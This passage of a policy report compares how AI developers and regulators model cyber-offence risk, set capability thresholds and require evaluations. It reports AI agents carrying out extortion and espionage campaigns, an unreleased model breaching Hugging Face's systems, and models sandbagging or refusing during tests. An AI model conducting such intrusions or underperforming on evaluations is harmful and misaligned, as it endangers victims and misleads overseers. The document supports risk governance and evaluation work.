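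In Map 5.1 of the Berkeley profile, which has a wider scope, Barrett and colleagues ask developers to document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, including beneficial ones. The evidence can come from the expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and people outside the development team. They also want developers to consider "correlated robustness failures", where many systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they all rely on one model. Such a failure needs no attacker, so it falls outside NIST's draft, as does an attack that a model carries out without being asked.

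### SaferAI's nine risk models

The most detailed published attempt at these calculations comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built risk models for nine kinds of attack, from phishing by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They estimated the chance of success by splitting the attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and multiplying the chances of completing each stage. They linked the factors in a Bayesian network, a map of which probabilities depend on which. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using such networks to set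 thresholds.

In their baseline for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, for example, they assume that ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 6.4% chance of success, based on estimates for steps such as lateral movement (65%) and encrypting the victim's files (80%). A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery rather than the ransom. Multiplying the four figures gives about $102 million in losses a year.

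Murray and colleagues checked whether the estimate was plausible. It implies ransom income of about $20 million a year for the ten groups, or about $600 million when scaled up to all the attackers they think are active. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put global ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million. The two totals are reasonably close, but the comparison tests only the ransom part of the estimate.

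Murray and colleagues then estimated what AI would change. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached looked at tasks from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For each task, the experts estimated what the four factors would be if attackers had an AI model that could solve it. They made their estimates alone, discussed them as a group, and then estimated again. One scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, so Murray and colleagues used human experts only for the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, they had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. A computer then drew values at random from the estimated ranges, many thousands of times, to produce a spread of possible losses.

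The AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase in amateur phishing. Expected harm was higher still with a hypothetical AI model able to solve the hardest tasks. No single factor explained the increases. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor, although NIST expects automation to be especially powerful in cyber-attacks. The simulated experts reasoned that more attempts would raise the risk of arrest, and that attackers would lack the infrastructure to run them.

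In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the harm. The simulated experts predicted that the AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That could be true, but Murray and colleagues traced part of the apparent reduction to a flaw in the method. The simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which excluded some of the very large losses and lowered the average.

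Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, and the differences between their estimates are another reason for caution. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The increase in total harm based on the human experts' estimates was in places more than ten times as large as that based on the simulated experts'. If the same bias affects the other eight scenarios, their results are too low.

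The results are also becoming outdated. When Murray and colleagues ran their simulations, the best AI model solved 55% of Cybench. By July 2026, the best models solved about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues had ruled the benchmark out as an indicator for that reason. By Cybench score, today's best models are closer to the hypothetical future model in Murray and colleagues' paper than to the one it calls "state of the art".

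### A $68 billion estimate

Anterola and colleagues built their own harm model as part of a proposal for common thresholds. They divided the $500 billion baseline among ten types of attack and estimated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add about $67.9 billion in harm a year.

The estimate for ransomware attacks on large organisations starts from 50,000 attempts a year and adds an assumed 10%, or 5,000, for AI. It uses a 60% success rate for the added attempts because Mythos Preview completed six out of ten runs through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. At $4 million per successful attack, the added harm is $12 billion a year.

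The $12 billion figure depends heavily on the 60% success rate, which comes from a test network and may not hold against real companies. Anterola and colleagues also tried multiplying the chances of completing each stage, as SaferAI does, and got 8.4%. They acknowledge that both percentages are estimates of the same thing but do not resolve the difference. Using 8.4% would reduce the $12 billion to about $1.7 billion.

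On the other hand, the sum includes only the extra attempts and leaves out any benefit to the attackers already making the other 50,000, who succeed 50% of the time in the baseline. If the model also raised their success rate to 60%, the added harm would grow by another $20 billion. NIST's attainment route would include this gain.

About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from high-volume crime such as phishing, invoice fraud and common malware. Even for a model that never completed the simulated attack, the total would be about $49.9 billion. The total is therefore mostly an estimate of AI-assisted fraud and is a poor measure of autonomous cyber-offence. The estimate also includes no benefit to defenders from AI. If better defences prevented three-quarters of the harm from high-volume crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

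Anterola and colleagues say they chose the inputs themselves to illustrate the method, and they do not want anyone to use the figures for release decisions without independent validation.

### Whether such estimates can guide decisions

The main objection to this work is that the estimates are too uncertain to act on. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' estimates for late-2025 AI give a 90% range from about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year, a roughly 200-fold difference. The human experts also had trouble with the task. One gave a figure for harm-related activity with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every benchmark task, regardless of difficulty.

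Some participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that a more detailed risk model may only give "a false sense of accuracy" when its data are poor. Nobody can check the most important results against past events, as an insurer can check a flood model against flood records, because the AI catastrophes in question have not happened and the assessment is meant to prevent them. Using AI models as experts adds another difficulty, because they are the same kind of system as those being assessed.

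Murray and colleagues accept much of this and advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers because specific estimates help experts see where they disagree. Two people can both call a risk "moderate" without finding out that one expects ten criminal groups and the other a thousand. Murray and colleagues also point out that nuclear power and aviation took decades to develop their methods. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still uses structured expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants.

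Jackson and colleagues, who include Murray, add that a risk model can be useful even if its totals are wrong. Two models might give very different estimates of yearly losses but identify the same safeguard as the most helpful. Modellers can also vary each input to see how much it changes the result, then collect better data on the inputs with the largest effect, since errors in the others matter less.

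This argument justifies building the models more than it justifies relying on their totals. A ranking may be enough for a developer choosing between two safeguards, but deciding whether a risk is acceptable requires knowing roughly how large it is, and the published estimates can't yet show that. The estimates also don't match the legal definitions well. SB 53's $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident, whereas most of the $67.9 billion comes from many small crimes, each far below that threshold.

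## Setting the level at which a capability triggers action

Most developers tie their safeguards to capability thresholds, because nobody can yet estimate with much confidence how much harm a model would add. How well these thresholds work depends on where developers set them and whether anyone can tell that a model has reached one.

### Risk, capability and compute

A rule for when to act can refer to the risk itself, to a capability that creates the risk, or to something easier to measure that tends to rise with capability. If the concern is a ransomware gang using a model to move through hospital networks, a risk threshold might require action when the model would add more than $100 million a year to ransomware losses. A capability threshold might require it when the model can get from one hospital machine to the backup server by itself. The usual indirect measure is the computing power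 used in training, as in the EU AI Act's cut-off of 10^25 operations.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, compares thresholds based on compute, risk and capability. Compute is the easiest to measure, but more of it doesn't always mean more danger. One reason, given in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. Risk thresholds address harm directly but require developers to forecast it. Capabilities track risk better than compute does and are easier to measure than risk, so capability thresholds have become the most common kind for cyber-offence.

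These options can be combined. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using compute to decide which models need a closer look, then comparing each one with an existing model to see whether it is materially more capable.

Meta uses a variant that the Forum calls an outcome-based threshold. The developer describes a harmful result and assesses how much the model would help bring it about. One of Meta's outcomes is the automated, end-to-end compromise of a company network that follows best security practices. In effect, this is close to a capability threshold, since OpenAI's Critical level also describes a complete attack.

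### The companies' cyber thresholds

OpenAI rates a model High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The framework gives two examples. The model might run a whole attack by itself on a target that is "reasonably hardened", or it might automate the work of finding and using flaws that are "operationally relevant". OpenAI rates a model Critical if, with no human intervention, it can write working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, for many critical systems that are well protected in real life. A model also counts as Critical if a person can set it a broad goal and leave it to plan a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish.

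OpenAI expects a High model to multiply attacks of the kind that already happen, which could upset the balance between attackers and defenders. It fears that a Critical model could let a single actor cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. A High rating therefore requires safeguards before release, while a Critical rating also requires them during development. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model.

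OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes the High level differently from the framework, as the ability to develop "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems" or to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. Assisting is easier than automating, so a model might meet this definition without meeting the framework's. A model could also meet only the framework's, because an "operationally relevant" vulnerability might be an old flaw that many owners have not repaired rather than a zero-day. The matching tier in OpenAI's governance framework adds an attacker ("small organizations") and gives technical novelty and consistent operation as examples of what the model can do.

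Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) sets only one capability level for cyber-offence. A model reaches this "critical capability level" when it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Version 3.1 introduced lower "tracked" levels, at which a model could do significant but not severe harm, for CBRN weapons and misalignment. It did not add one for cyber-offence, but an alert threshold below the critical level prompts a closer assessment.

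The Frontier Model Forum reproduces the thresholds that Microsoft and Amazon had in January 2026. Microsoft has four levels. At Low, a model can do little more than gather public information, and at Medium it helps an unskilled person with phishing and similar low-level attacks. At High, it gives people of low to medium skill "meaningful uplift" in carrying out highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure. At Critical, it helps a low-skilled person find and exploit major vulnerabilities, or enables a well-resourced expert to develop and carry out "novel and effective strategies against hardened targets". Amazon has one threshold, which a model reaches if it would enable someone with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of hacking to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation, beyond what public research and tools already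 allow.

Anthropic's scaling policy has treated cyber-offence more loosely. Version 2.2, from 2025, describes the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", with zero-day exploit chains, complex malware and hard-to-detect intrusions as examples. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, which compares the industry's thresholds, lists a risk level for OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon but none for Anthropic. The Forum was still giving the same wording in January 2026, but Anthropic restructured the policy a month later in version 3.0, so the wording may not match version 3.4.

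Anthropic puts graded cyber tiers in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote with SB 53 in mind. According to the same comparison, an attack's seriousness under this framework depends partly on its novelty, its persistence and how far it is automated.

The table compares the thresholds on four points. "Not stated" means that the threshold does not cover the point, even if the developer covers it elsewhere.

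| Threshold | Attacker's skill | Target | Human involvement | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Not stated | "Reasonably hardened", or anything with a relevant flaw | Little, in the two examples given | Not stated |
| OpenAI Critical | Not stated | Many hardened critical systems, or hardened targets | None, or only setting a goal | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | "Severe" |
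| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Not stated | Not stated | Any, since the model may "enhance or automate" | "Destructive" attacks |
| Microsoft High | Low to medium | Includes critical infrastructure | A person attacks with the model's help | "Highly disruptive or destructive" |
| Microsoft Critical | Low, or expert with ample resources | Hardened, for the expert | A person attacks with the model's help | Not stated |
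| Amazon | Moderate | New, high-value vulnerabilities | A person directs, the model automates the exploit | Not stated |

To rate a model Critical, a tester has to show that it has the relevant skill, but not that it could cause severe harm as OpenAI defines it for the whole framework. OpenAI's threat model links the skill to that harm.

### Two real campaigns

Two attacks that Anthropic investigated in 2025, described in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, show how much the wording of a threshold matters. In one, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. The agent scanned for weak points, broke into networks, stole data and wrote ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI do 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against government agencies and technology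 companies.

The extortion campaign fits Microsoft's High level fairly well, because the attacker was unskilled and the disruption was serious. It fits Amazon's threshold poorly, because the account gives no sign of newly discovered vulnerabilities. Whether it meets OpenAI's High level may depend on how well the 17 victims had protected their networks, even though the level is meant to assess the model.

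The spying campaign is closer to OpenAI's High level. People still did 10–20% of the work, so on a strict reading it falls short of Critical. It also fits Anthropic's old wording poorly in one respect, because the spies wanted to steal information and the threshold refers to "destructive" attacks. However, one of the threshold's examples is a hard-to-detect network intrusion of this kind.

More generally, the Frontier Model Forum observes that the frameworks mostly concern help for people with little skill and usually do not set thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced groups, who may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception. A model that made a state's hackers five times as productive, but still needed their guidance, could stay below Amazon's threshold and OpenAI's Critical level. It might still reach OpenAI's High level, because that threshold covers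 removing bottlenecks and gives the two kinds of automation only as examples.

The emphasis on hardened targets leaves out high-volume crime, whose victims are often badly protected. Anterola and colleagues attributed most of their estimated added harm to this kind of crime. A model that automated fraud against small businesses would not need to defeat a hardened system. Meta covers this in a separate outcome, "widespread economic damage" through large-scale fraud and scams. The Forum leaves open whether developers should set thresholds by the total effect of many novice attackers or by what one attacker could do with the model.

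### What would show that "many hardened" systems are at risk

OpenAI's threshold does not provide a list of critical systems, a standard for "hardened", a number that counts as "many", or a rule about how much help a person may give. A tester would need all four to show that a model meets the threshold's exploit condition.

OpenAI had to decide without them when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in September 2026. The expert-led evidence it described came from a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI also reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. It worried that the answers might have been in the training data, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, the model found and used two zero-days.

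This is strong evidence of skill, but it covers few kinds of system. Whether it amounts to "many" depends partly on whether a system means a machine or a product. A flaw in a popular operating system can expose millions of machines, so a single product might be enough if each machine counts. If only different products count, OpenAI was generalising from a small sample. That generalisation is reasonable for other software of the same kind, because browsers and operating systems are among the best-protected programs. It is less certain for power station controllers, which run different software and often require different knowledge to attack.

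OpenAI's plain-language summary of the result is also looser than the threshold. It describes a model that finds and exploits flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". That description would still fit if a person stepped in twice during a week's work, but the threshold excludes human intervention.

The meaning of "hardened" also changes over time. The Frontier Model Forum reports limited consensus on what security "best practice" means, and protection that is exceptional now may be ordinary in two years. If defenders use AI to repair their software, a model will need more skill to meet the same written threshold. That may be sensible, since the danger depends on the defences a model would face, but it means that comparing two models against the threshold requires knowing when their developers tested them.

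A developer can avoid some of these problems by treating a threshold as crossed whenever it cannot rule that out. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model was. OpenAI describes this as a general practice, which it has followed even without direct evidence that a model had crossed a threshold. The rule tends to make a vague threshold trigger action earlier, but it does not remove the vagueness, because a developer that sets a high bar for "many" will find it easier to rule the threshold out.

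*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, called the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one "extremely high". It also warned that AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before automating their work. OpenAI first released a model it treated as High in February 2026 and rated Astra Critical about seven months later, sooner than critics of the wording had expected the upper level to matter.

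### What would show that uplift is "sufficient"

Google DeepMind's threshold raises a different problem, because the natural way to measure uplift, a controlled trial, can't show whether a model has reached it. In such a trial, some people attempt hacking tasks with the model and others attempt them without it. Suppose beginners complete 10% of the tasks without the model and 30% with it. The model has tripled their success rate, but under the threshold, uplift is "sufficient" if it leads to enough additional expected harm. That depends on how many beginners would attack, how often, and how much harm each successful attack would do, which the trial doesn't measure.

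Google DeepMind's threshold is therefore close to a risk threshold, even though the company classes it as a capability level. To apply it strictly, the company would need the kind of harm estimate that Murray and colleagues advise against using for decisions. It would also need a figure for "severe scale", which the threshold does not give.

One strength of the threshold is that it compares models with a world without generative AI, so it captures increases in risk that build up over several releases. If each new model increased attackers' success by 10% over the model before, no single release would look alarming, but after five releases the increase would be about 61%. However, a fair trial is hard to run because the control group must work without tools that many attackers now use every day.

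When Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may instead compare its model with other public models. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing one more probably adds little risk. This is often true of a single release, but every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and then none has a reason to be the first to adopt stronger safeguards.

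Several companies describe uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Forum accepts that developers must use their own judgement about what these words mean, which makes it harder to compare companies. It suggests that the industry try to agree on a definition.

### What outside rules leave to the developer

Under both the Berkeley profile and the EU Code, developers set the level at which a capability triggers action. In its general framework, NIST asks organisations to determine and document how much risk they will tolerate, but does not prescribe the amount. In Map 1.5 of the Berkeley profile, Barrett and colleagues apply this by asking developers to set and document thresholds for unacceptable risk. They follow NIST's principle that when catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage them.

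Under Measure 4.1 of the EU Code, a signatory must define its risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and may add the model's propensities, estimates of risk or other metrics. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The signatory must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be or which tier is too dangerous.

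OpenAI may already have difficulty meeting the requirement for an unreached tier. Its governance framework has three cyber tiers, and the highest repeats the Critical threshold, which Astra has met. Unless the fuller version that OpenAI gives the AI Office has a fourth tier, the framework has no higher tier for a more capable model. OpenAI has promised to revise its Preparedness Framework to "better reflect the capabilities of future models", so the revision may add a higher level.

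The Code also requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. A forecast gives a developer time to prepare safeguards in advance. OpenAI's 7 August announcement about Astra shows why that matters, because it followed evaluations from "the past few days" and a conclusion reached the night before.

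### Capability thresholds against risk thresholds

The best argument for capability thresholds is that a developer can test whether a model has reached one before anyone is harmed. A laboratory can find out whether a model escapes a browser's sandbox without knowing how many criminals would use it, and laboratories that disagree about the result can repeat the test. An estimate of yearly losses cannot be checked this way, and a developer that wanted to release a model could bring the estimate under the limit by adjusting an uncertain input.

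Capability thresholds are limited because capability is only one part of risk. The same model is less dangerous when twenty vetted testers use it than when millions of people do, and less dangerous still if defenders have already used it to repair their software. A risk threshold can account for these factors. It also lets a society compare dangers. For example, a society that tolerates a certain chance of a deadly chemical accident could check whether it is accepting a much higher chance of a deadly cyber-attack.

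*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, by Jackson, Raman and colleagues, argues for numerical thresholds because developers need to know when they are getting close to one. They can't judge how close they are to a threshold worded as "many hardened systems". The paper also criticises industry thresholds for not being based on specific threat models and government thresholds for being vague.

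In practice, the largest developers use both capability thresholds and judgements about risk, at different stages. Google DeepMind treats a model that has reached none of its capability levels as acceptable. If a model has reached one, the company judges whether safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to "an acceptable level". It has not published a limit for that judgement, so the most important part of the process is also the hardest for outsiders to check. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter review of the update, welcomes the new tracked levels but similarly criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

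In their defence, developers say the science is too young for fixed limits. Google DeepMind states that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and that safeguards should be in proportion to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". OpenAI says that some of its tests can help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score on them doesn't establish that it has. It therefore combines test scores with expert red-teaming and outside assessments in a "holistic judgment". A fixed pass mark would also become outdated quickly, as Cybench did once the best models could solve nearly all of it.

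These are good reasons not to let one test score decide everything, but weaker reasons for having no numbers at all, because some companies have published a few. The AI company Magic set a threshold in 2024 that a model reaches if it makes discovering new zero-days, or breaking critical infrastructure, at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert. The same policy also describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing and has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. Meta's zero-day scenario concerns flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. Outsiders can use these figures to argue that a developer has got the answer wrong, though applying them still takes judgement, since a "substantial chance" could be 10% or 50%.

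### Deriving a threshold from a Bayesian network

Jackson, Raman and colleagues propose a way to connect the two kinds of threshold. They start from the risk and use a Bayesian network, as Murray and colleagues do, to work out which evidence about a model should trigger action. New evidence changes the probability of the factor it concerns, such as the model's skill or the strength of the victim's defences, and the network carries that change through to the estimate of harm.

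In an example with invented figures, experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model would give phishing gangs substantial help, which would add $500 million a year in losses. The expected added harm is $100 million a year, below the $200 million a year above which the developer has promised to act.

The developer then runs a test. A model that would really help the gangs passes it 90% of the time, and one that would not help them passes 30% of the time, because the test is easier than real crime. If the model passes, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that it would help:

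(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 43%

If the model passes the test, the expected harm rises to about $214 million, which is over the limit. If it fails, the probability falls to about 3% and the expected harm to about $17 million. Passing the test is therefore a capability threshold derived from a stated tolerance for risk.

The network is most useful when there are several pieces of evidence. If the model passed a second test of the same quality and the two results were independent, the probability would rise to about 69%. The results would not be independent if the model had seen the answers to both tests during training. A network can include that possibility as a separate factor, so that the second pass raises the probability by less.

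Jackson, Raman and colleagues apply the method to phishing. They examine how AI changes the realism of messages, the targeting of victims, the infrastructure behind an attack and the number of attacks, as well as AI-based countermeasures. They turn these qualitative findings into measurable variables and combine them into an estimate of risk. They use the case to illustrate the method and do not propose a definitive threshold. Phishing is one of the easier kinds of cybercrime to model because it is common and leaves a good deal of data. Far less data would be available for modelling an attack on a power grid by an autonomous model.

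The result can also depend heavily on the initial guess. If the experts had started from 10% instead of 20%, the same test result would have given a probability of 25% and an expected harm of $125 million, and the developer would not have had to act. An outsider could at least see that the result depended on the 10% and ask for the reasons behind it, which is difficult with a holistic judgement. No test result can show that the $200 million limit is right, because the limit is the amount of harm the developer is willing to let other people bear.

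## What evaluation each framework requires

A threshold has no effect unless somebody tests for it, and a bad test can make a model look safer than it is. For example, a model might fail a hacking task because it had poor tools or was trained to refuse. The frameworks therefore cover how to test as well as what to test for, but some of their rules are more binding than others.

The EU Code requires signatories to use outside testers unless an exception applies. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to work with them "as appropriate". SB 53 prescribes no tests and only requires developers to describe how they use outside testers, so a developer that never uses them could probably comply by saying so.

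The table compares the rules on the timing of tests and on elicitation, which is the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. The Anthropic row describes version 2.2 of the company's policy because the current version no longer sets fixed tests. The Shanghai row describes how the laboratory tests models in practice.

| Document | Force | When to test | Elicitation | Safeguards during capability tests |
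|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Duty for signatories | Light tests in development, full evaluation before market release and after important changes | State of the art, and at least equal to likely attackers | Testers get the version with the fewest |
| Barrett and colleagues | Advice | Early versions, the final version, and after new findings | Ample expert time and foreseeable tools | Test before and after fine-tuning |
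| NIST AI 800-1 draft | Advice | During training, after it, and inside a product | Maximise performance and allow for any gap with attackers | Consider testing with and without them |
| SB 53 | Duty to describe a method and follow it | Developer decides | No rule | No rule |
| Shanghai, in practice | Advice | Mostly after other developers release a model | Left to the tester | Stay on in other developers' closed models |
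| OpenAI | Company promise | Before each release the framework covers, and some internal uses | Best settings and tools available | A version that hardly ever refuses |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Company promise | At set increases in computing power or after six months of improvements | Match realistic attackers | A version without safety training |
| Google DeepMind | Company promise | Regularly, with a closer look at an alert threshold | Add tools that real users would have | Left to the company |

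### During training or only before release

Testing only the final version of a model has practical advantages. It is the version people will use, and late training can change what a model can do, so early results soon go out of date. Thorough tests also take weeks of expert time.

However, a model can do harm before its release. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the model that breached Hugging Face's systems was unreleased and was not Astra. Tests during development can also give a company early warning, as OpenAI's did with Astra.

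NIST and the Berkeley profile by Barrett and colleagues both advise testing at several stages. The profile recommends that red teams test an early version of the model before further fine-tuning, then test the final version in case the fine-tuning introduced new abilities or weaknesses.

The Future of Life Institute's edition of the EU Code requires two levels of testing. During development, a signatory runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses and justifies, such as a date, an amount of training compute, or a model gaining new tools. These tests don't have to meet the strict standards in the Code's Appendix 3. The signatory must run the full evaluation before it puts the model on the EU market, and again if something undermines the case for accepting the model's risks. It must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless those models' abilities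 are unchanged or a more capable model will follow within a month.

A company could therefore use a new model internally for months after only light tests. The Code directs signatories to deepen the assessment if those tests, or incidents, give cause for concern, but the signatory decides what counts as cause. SB 53 places more emphasis on internal use, requiring a developer to describe how it reviews its assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.

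Some companies have used fixed triggers. In 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods) and after every three months of fine-tuning. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy used a fourfold increase or six months. Fixed triggers make it harder to put off a test, but they can miss a sudden gain from a change that takes little compute, such as better tools. The Code's flexible triggers can catch such gains if the signatory chooses them well.

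### Cheap tests and deep ones

A month of expert testing is impractical at every stage of training, so NIST suggests starting with automated tests, or others that need few resources, that could show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If the result is unclear or worrying, the developer moves on to slower and more precise tests.

This works because easy tasks give lopsided evidence. Appendix C of the NIST draft lists five ways in which a test can relate to the misuse it stands for. Applied to the ransomware gang that wants to move through hospital networks, they might look like this:

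- A close match would be an authorised attempt to break into a real hospital network.
- A safe proxy would need the same skills in a setting where success harms nobody, such as a copy of the network.
- A subtask would be one step of the attack, such as getting from the first machine to the backup server.
- A task with similar demands might be a legitimate network repair.
- A simpler task might be to spot a security flaw in a few lines of code.

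NIST treats simple tasks as a way to rule danger out, and reserves claims about real-world ability for tests that closely resemble the misuse. A model that can't spot the flaw in a few lines of code almost certainly can't run the whole attack, provided that it performed at its full ability in the test, but one that spots the flaw might still fail at everything else.

OpenAI has a similar system, in which automated "scalable evaluations" suggest whether a model may have crossed a threshold and "deep dives" check those findings with expert red-teaming or other resource-intensive work. The danger in any such system is that the result of a light test can determine whether the deeper one is run. Repeating a light test at ten points in training gives little extra protection if the same unsuitable software limits the model's performance each time. The Code addresses this by requiring a full evaluation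 before market release, even if every light test was reassuring.

Neither kind of test finds dangers that nobody thought of. The Code therefore requires some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. Barrett and colleagues, citing Anthropic, suggest that experts may need more than 100 hours with a model to understand its abilities in one field. They also warn that shallow red-teaming can give false assurance.

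Some risks have no good test. Under Measure 3.2 of the Berkeley profile, a developer keeps a list of these risks, reviews it, and describes in words any risk it can't quantify. It also monitors how people use the released model, including what they write about it in online forums, and repeats the risk assessment if users discover an important new ability. Under Measure 1.1, the developer records which risks it did not measure, and why.

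### How hard the testers must try

Testers measuring what a model can do have to remove whatever hides its ability, such as refusals. A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, and an attacker may find a wording that gets past the refusal.

The Code sets two minimum levels of elicitation. Testers must match what attackers in the risk scenario could do to improve the model's performance, and they must match the tools and software that ordinary users are likely to connect to it. They can give the model more computing time, write better instructions, fine-tune it, or build scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets a model plan and act over many steps. They must also reduce the chance of sandbagging.

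The elicitation effort that testers must match depends on which attackers the signatory's scenario involves. Amateur criminals' efforts are easy to match, whereas a state agency could spend months building tools for the model. The Code limits the effect of this choice by also requiring state-of-the-art elicitation in every case. NIST asks only that, if the testers had fewer resources than an attacker would, the developer allow for the difference when interpreting the results.

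Testing a model with its safeguards switched off measures only its capability, so the Code also requires separate tests of whether the safeguards withstand attack. The signatory's report must then compare the risk with the safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. NIST similarly recommends giving a red team a clear goal, at least as much information as an attacker would have, and extra help if it has less time or skill than the attacker. Barrett and colleagues want red teams to check whether further training would remove the safeguards from models that anyone will be able to download.

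Outside testers usually can't do all of this. The Shanghai laboratory has to test American companies' closed models as those companies offer them, so a model may score low because it refuses a task rather than because it lacks the skill. The laboratory's results are independent of the developers, but an in-house test may come closer to measuring a model's full ability.

### In-house and outside testers

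A developer's own staff know the model best, can start testing before it is finished, and don't have to send a dangerous system outside the company. But their employer wants to release the model, so they have more reason than outside testers to hope for a low score on tests of dangerous capabilities. Outside testers may also have skills the company lacks, such as experience of attacking industrial equipment. The table shows how each document divides testing between the two groups and what developers should report.

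| Document | Who tests | What to record | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | In-house teams and independent outsiders, with two exceptions | Methods, results, elicitation and sample outputs, for the AI Office | A summary, where it helps to assess or reduce the risk |
| Barrett and colleagues | Teams separate from development, and outside groups as appropriate | Risks, including those left unmeasured | System cards, without sensitive details |
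| NIST AI 800-1 draft | The developer, with capable and independent red teams | Tasks, results and enough detail to repeat each test | Regular transparency reports |
| SB 53 | Developer decides and describes its use of third parties | Summaries of risk from internal use, for the state | The framework, and a summary of assessments at release |
| Shanghai, in practice | The laboratory | Results by model and risk | A research paper |
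| OpenAI | Staff, and third parties where OpenAI sees a need and finds it feasible | A capabilities report for its Safety Advisory Group | Scope, results and reasoning for major releases |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Staff, with advice from outside experts | A capability report | A summary at release |
| Google DeepMind | Staff, and outside testers where useful | Left to the company | Model cards and safety reports |

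The Code has the most detailed rules on independent evaluators. An evaluator must be independent of the signatory in finance, operations and management, and must have expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, and adequate security. The signatory must not store or analyse the evaluator's inputs and outputs without permission, which makes it harder for the signatory to train a model on the test or prepare a response to an unwelcome result.

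Under the Code, in-house and outside teams both need enough access and time. Access includes the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, the model's written reasoning and internal calculations. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. It also calls for engineers who can find software faults or refusals that make a score too low.

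Outside testing continues after release, when signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version and to a version with minimal safeguards. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, and they can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

OpenAI's commitment is weaker because the company decides whether a release warrants third-party testing. In version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic added a different kind of check, in which outside experts review some of its risk reports. These reviewers can find a bad argument but may not find a capability that the original tests missed.

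### When the Code excuses a signatory

One of the two situations in which a signatory can go without independent evaluators is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have passed a full assessment that the signatory has reported to the AI Office. The signatory must also know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

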